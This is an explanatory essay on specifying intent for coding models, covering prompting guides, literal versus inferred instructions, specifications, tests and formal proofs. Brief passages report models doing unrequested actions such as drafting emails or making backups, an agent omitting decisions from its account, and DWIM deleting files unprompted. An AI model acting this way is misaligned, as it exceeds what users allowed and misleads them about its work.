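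Experts also got more work from each message. A typical novice's message led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of tasks and users. After adjusting for them, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more actions (1.09⁴) and 63% more output (1.13⁴).

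### Prompting guides from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the companies that train the models published advice on how to instruct them, largely warning developers that the models would guess less about what they wanted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, the company trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred people's intentions more freely. Prompts written for older models might stop working, because GPT-4.1 was less likely to follow rules that were only implied. But one firm sentence was usually enough to correct its behaviour.

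OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an instruction that is too unclear for such a model, because it doesn't specify what the information should be relevant to. Anthropic gave similar advice for its Claude 4 models, which it had trained to follow instructions more precisely. It said that customers who had liked earlier models going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for that behavior.

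Even a model that takes instructions more literally does more than execute them as written. In one of OpenAI's examples, the entire problem description is "Bug: Typerror...". GPT-4.1 replied that this was too vague to start debugging, listed what it needed to know, and then began looking through the project's files. It had standing instructions to keep going until it had solved the problem and to look things up instead of guessing. OpenAI reports that these two instructions, with a third about planning, raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal version of a coding benchmark by nearly 20%. But nobody is available to answer questions in that benchmark, so we can't tell from the score when it would have been better to ask.

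By 2026, some of the advice was to write less. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that one brief instruction can replace a list of unwanted behaviours, and that detailed instructions written for older models can make the results worse. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

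This fits Akli and colleagues' finding that deleting a line from a prompt sometimes improves the code. But a system prompt mostly contains general instructions for the agent, and it can't specify what a particular user wants. Being able to remove most of it doesn't mean that users can leave out most of their requirements.

The companies still ask for detail about the task. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models from 2026, compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's habits. It recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, on the grounds that whatever confuses the colleague will confuse Claude too. This test resembles the sandwich exercise, except that the colleague isn't trying to misunderstand.

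One of Anthropic's examples would probably fail this test. Anthropic improves the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" by adding a request for as many relevant features as possible. The new prompt shows that the person wants something ambitious, but a colleague would still have to ask which figures the dashboard should show and who will see them.

In another example, the improved prompt adds a few words to a ban on ellipses, explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. This reason also covers cases the writer didn't list, such as emoji and long web addresses. Anthropic gives similar advice for Fable 5, suggesting that prompts explain who the work is for and what it will let them do. A single reason can settle several of the 20 open choices in the earlier calculation, including some the writer never thought of.

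More detail about method can also cause problems. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* warns that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when changing course would be better, and will fill in vague ones with assumptions based on common industry practice. It also describes things so obvious that a person would never write them down but would recognise them on sight. People can hardly list these in advance, so they have to see some of the work first.

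### Obeying the words or inferring the wish

Between 2025 and 2026, models moved unevenly from following instructions literally to inferring what people want. Anthropic still notes that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 follow instructions literally. Its guide for Fable 5 addresses the opposite problem, that the model sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when a request is unclear, the company's newest large model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation.

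Every developer of an agent has to choose how far it should go beyond the literal wording of a request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" Claude will sometimes only list suggestions, as the user literally asked, even if the user wanted it to make the changes.

The best default depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the chance that the user wants the changes made. If the agent wrongly stops at suggestions, the user loses W by having to ask again. If it wrongly edits the code, the user loses U by having to inspect and undo the changes. Editing is cheaper on average when

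q × W > (1 − q) × U

Suppose 70% of users who write this sentence want edits and the rest want only suggestions. Asking again for edits takes one minute, and undoing unwanted edits takes five. The average user then loses 0.7 minutes if the agent only makes suggestions and 1.5 minutes if it edits, so the agent should follow the literal request even though most users want more. If undoing the edits takes only one minute, editing loses the average user 0.3 minutes and becomes the better choice.

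OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 follows roughly this logic. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. The model should stop if the scope changes significantly, it can't proceed or the user needs to make a decision, and before doing anything destructive or irreversible. A rule like this would have made DWIM wait for a reply before it began deleting files.

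Stating an assumption reduces U, because the user can object before more work depends on it. But the model can only state assumptions it has identified, and Fang and colleagues' tool found many decisions an agent had left out of its account. A developer can also reduce the delay caused by asking. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

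Developers who write one prompt for thousands of users have another reason to prefer a model that follows instructions literally. They can test how it responds to a rule and add a sentence to correct it, whereas a model that infers intentions may depart from the rule in cases they never tested. That predictability is less useful to someone typing a casual request, who benefits more from a good guess at what they meant.

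Anthropic provides two ready-made instructions for developers to choose between. Under one, Claude should infer the most useful action and take it when the user's intention is unclear. Under the other, it should offer information and recommendations until the user explicitly requests changes. A developer who puts either one in a system prompt applies it to every user, even though one person who asks about improving a function may want edits and another may want an opinion.

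## Written specifications, tests and machine-checked proofs

A developer who tells a model what result to produce, and lets it choose the method, is writing a specification instead of steps. This takes fewer words but may not require less precision.

### Sorting a list of numbers

To sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest, a programmer could write a function that goes through the list, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, swaps the two if the first is larger, and repeats this until a whole pass makes no swaps.

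A specification leaves out the steps and describes the output. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order. But an empty list is in order, so a function that throws everything away satisfies it. The next attempt adds that the output contains the same items as the input. Given 2, 1, 2, the output 1, 2 also contains the same items, if you only ask which numbers occur. The specification has to require that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For an input list a and an output list b, the formal version is:

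- b[i] ≤ b[j] for all positions i < j
- count(x, b) = count(x, a) for every number x

The programmer who wrote the steps didn't have to think about losing numbers, because swapping neighbours can't lose any. The person writing the specification doesn't need to know a sorting method, but has to state that the sorted list must contain every number from the original.

Tests are a third way of stating what you want. One test requires that 3, 1, 2 become 1, 2, 3, and another requires that 2, 1, 2 become 1, 2, 2. This table compares what each version rules out.

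| What the function does | "Sort this list" | The two tests | First formal line only | Both formal lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Drops repeated numbers | Unclear | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Puts the largest number first | Unclear | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Sorts up to three numbers, returns longer lists unchanged | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
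| Sorts correctly but takes hours on a long list | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

"Sort this list" rules out returning an empty list only because the reader knows what sorting is. The tests settle two questions that the instruction left open, but they cover only two lists. The two formal lines together cover every list, and for plain numbers exactly one output satisfies both. They still allow the slow function because they include no requirement about speed.

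If the function sorts a list of employees by age, the formal lines also allow two 40-year-olds to come out in either order. A payroll clerk might not care, or might need them to keep their original order in the list. Models tested in ClarifyCodeBench hardly ever asked about certain omissions, including missing rules for ties.

A postcondition is a condition that a program's output must satisfy. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for postconditions that language models write, distinguishes correctness from completeness. "The output is in order" is a correct postcondition for sorting because every properly sorted list satisfies it, but it is incomplete because some wrong outputs satisfy it too.

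### Approving tests instead of writing them

Most people can read a test more easily than a formula, and a model can draft the test for them. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool based on this idea. One example is an MBPP exercise to write a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description doesn't specify whether "aa_bb_cc" counts. TiCoder has a model write several programs and tests, then asks the user whether the function should return true for "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that returns true for that input.

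It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f)

A test scores 1 if it splits ten programs five and five, and either answer then removes half of them. It scores 0.11 if it splits them nine and one. When semantic collapse makes all ten behave alike, every test scores 0, so TiCoder can't use the scores to pick out a test that would expose their shared mistake.

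Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities each did three small tasks, using a different assistant for each task. Every task came with five programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had to identify the correct one. The first assistant only showed the five programs. With the second, the participant first approved or rejected two tests that a model had written, and the assistant removed the programs that were inconsistent with those answers. With the third, the participant saw the same test inputs but had to supply the results.

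| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

With so few people, the only statistically significant gain in correctness came from the version where people approved or rejected tests. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

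In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown the proposed answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. This is fairly good evidence that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. In another task, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

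If the user makes a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. The participants had a clear description of each task, and the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program. The study therefore shows that tests help people check for a result they already understand, but not that tests help them discover what they want. In a separate trial with a simulated user who always answered correctly, TiCoder raised the pass@1 of four models by about 46 points on average within five answers.

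### A document before the code

Since 2025, many developers have begun writing a specification and giving it to a coding agent, a practice they call spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) counts more than 70,000 GitHub repositories that use it. Amazon's tool Kiro divides the specification into three files, for requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit begins with a "constitution" of rules for the whole project, then takes the developer through a specification, a plan and a list of tasks.

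Written specifications are mostly ordinary language under headings. A requirements file for an online shop could include the line "products appear in order of price" without specifying which of two products at the same price comes first. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a study of 114 open-source repositories, warns that a developer can fill in every section of a template and still leave assumptions unstated or contradict the plan.

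There has been little independent evaluation. The EPIC study found that better specifications were associated with better code and more development activity, but it calls this evidence exploratory, and careful teams may simply write both better specifications and better code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers on three web projects, and states that it wasn't a controlled experiment. The closest to a controlled experiment is ReqClarifyBench, where writing down the requirements first led to better software.

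Some practitioners are unconvinced by written specifications. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) summarises a survey by Birgitta Böckeler, who observed that models still produce varying results from precise specifications. The paper also says that specification documents go out of date as the code changes, and that Kiro deletes them once a feature ships. The GitHub census found 98,574 Kiro artifacts, so they can't always be deleted.

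### Translating requirements into formal ones

A computer can check a program against a formal specification, but not against a requirements file. Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have asked language models to translate requirements into them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, trained two models to write specifications in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. Each specification states the postcondition twice, once in general form and once in a form the computer can run. For sorting, the runnable form might check an actual output by comparing each number with the next and counting the repeats. This let the researchers reward the models whenever the runnable form gave the right result on known examples. Given four attempts at each of 300 test problems, the larger model produced an acceptable specification for 14.3% of them before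 this training and 84.3% after, a higher share than any of the leading general models they tested.

"Acceptable" meant that a specification passed the tests and was approved by other models acting as judges. When Wang and colleagues reviewed the reference versions of those 300 problems by hand, they found errors in 21, although all had passed the same kinds of check. In nine cases, the general and runnable forms provably agreed but contained the same misunderstanding of the problem.

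A second study, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), checked specifications against deliberately incorrect programs, which a good specification should cause to fail verification. GPT-5.5 wrote considerably more specifications that the verification software could read than two other models did, and more of them made the incorrect programs fail. But only about a third of the specifications that did so were correct, because many made the programs fail for reasons unrelated to the deliberate error. Overall, GPT-5.5 produced only slightly more correct specifications than the other models.

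Newer models do far better when the original text is precise. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), models translated mathematical statements into Lean, and two judge models checked whether each translation kept the original meaning. One judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and the same share from Claude Opus 5.5. A review of the 54 rejections found only 4 real translation errors. If 54 rejections are 17% of the total, the two models translated about 320 statements, and the review found errors in just over 1% of them. Mathematical statements usually leave few choices open, but someone must still decide what a customer means by "the average", however well the model writes Lean.

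Using another model to check the translation helps, but the check is not reliable. *claimcheck* (2026) collects 3,234 requirements, each paired with a formal version that may or may not match. Leading models scored between 79.6 and 84.0 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to each kind of verdict. In Dafny, one of the four formal languages, the judging model objected to 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which the defect was in the requirement. Taking a majority vote among several translations is also unreliable, as semantic collapse would suggest, because models tend to repeat one another's errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes this problem and proposes translating into two formal languages so different in structure that a model is less likely to make the same mistake in both.

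### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Once a formal specification exists, a model can try to prove that a program satisfies it. Writing such proofs by hand used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem.

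The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find crashes. It can't cover every possible input, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs of 16 bytes alone. Claude turned 239 of these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification concerns whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 MB.

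Claude then wrote the proofs, which total 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted work of this kind. In *Prediction* (2025), he argued that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

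The work also revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) lists an image decoder bug that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed code.

Each proof covers every permitted input, which testing could not do, but it establishes only the property in the specification. A sorting function that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification like these, because it never crashes. The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor.

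The project could use much the same property 239 times because nobody wants a library to crash. In terms of the 20 open choices, this is one that practically everyone makes the same way, and the developers had already partly stated it by writing fuzz tests. But what a library should return is different for every library.

A property of the output can still leave gaps. In an example presented by the Lean project (Lean, 2026), an AI system wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. The system's code also passed zlib's existing tests, which gives users some protection against this gap.

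A verified program can also fail because of errors in the software that runs it. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proof hadn't covered.

### What a stated rule is worth

Bugs that break a rule without causing a crash give a rough measure of how much models gain from having the rule in writing. Anthropic collected 21 known bugs of this kind from four libraries and had its model Claude Mythos 5 look for them in the unrepaired code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results of four methods, of which two worked well:

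| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when it received the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code and trying out inputs | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from the researchers giving the model the exact rule that each bug broke, which hinted at what to look for. A developer writing rules in advance wouldn't know which one mattered.

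Models are also getting better at inferring rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without being given the rules. That figure may overstate its ability, because recent Claude models could recall most of the older bugs from training. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

But the owner of a new program may have a rule in mind that the code doesn't reflect yet. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that the start-ups now trying to verify the world's software face this problem, because somebody first has to specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

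### Reading a specification instead of writing one

The best reply is that a model can draft the specification, the program and the proof, and the person can read only the specification, which is usually far shorter than the other two. The sorting specification stays at two lines however complicated the sorting program becomes.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two Lean organisations confirmed within about a day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Proof checkers checked the 17 million lines, but people had to make sure that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because mathematicians have known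 what the statement should be since 1859.

Software specifications rarely get that much attention, and often there is no older version to compare them with. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise one of the company's tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this good news, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own specification and model. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in the argument, though the libraries and zlib support it.

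There is some evidence that drafted specifications help people. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students did 42 verification tasks in total, half of them with a tool that drafted the specifications. They succeeded more often and finished sooner with the tool. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated a model's specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Neither result shows that people notice when a draft is wrong, because students in the first study were given test methods that would pass only with a correct specification, and those in the second gave ratings without having to find errors.

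### Whether people notice the errors

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, up to ten short functions each. Each function came with a description and a model-written postcondition, and the programmers judged whether the postcondition was correct.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 either way. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing such conditions predicted performance.

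Adding an English explanation didn't help on average. People were less accurate with explanations that left out part of what the postcondition required than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation.

The incorrect postcondition that the most people missed was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return just 1. The incorrect postcondition requires 1, 1, because it doesn't remove a repeat in the first list, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed. The correct postcondition requires every returned item to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. Of the people who saw it, 92% approved it. An empty list meets these requirements whatever the two lists contain, so the postcondition has the same gap as the first attempt at specifying a sort. The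 participants weren't wrong to approve it, because the researchers asked about completeness separately.

Suppose 90% of a model's drafts are correct, and reviewers perform as these programmers did. Out of 100 drafts, they approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. About 7% of the approved drafts are incorrect, compared with 10% before review, and the reviewers send back 23 correct drafts.

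People may do better than this on real projects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions, and the participants were judging functions they hadn't asked for and spent only a couple of minutes on each. Someone who had to use the result might check it more carefully. Participants who caught an error took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it.

Concrete results seem easier to judge. In the TiCoder study, everyone who saw the proposed answer that "Hello_world" consists of lowercase letters rejected it, without having to read a formula. Of the five people who had to supply the answer, one got it wrong. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud for Kaufman and Murali, also often worked through a failing example, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A tool could produce the example before anyone is suspicious. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it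 could show that the specification allows an empty answer and let the reader decide whether that is acceptable. Most people, including many who can't read the specification, would see at once that the answer should be 2, 3.
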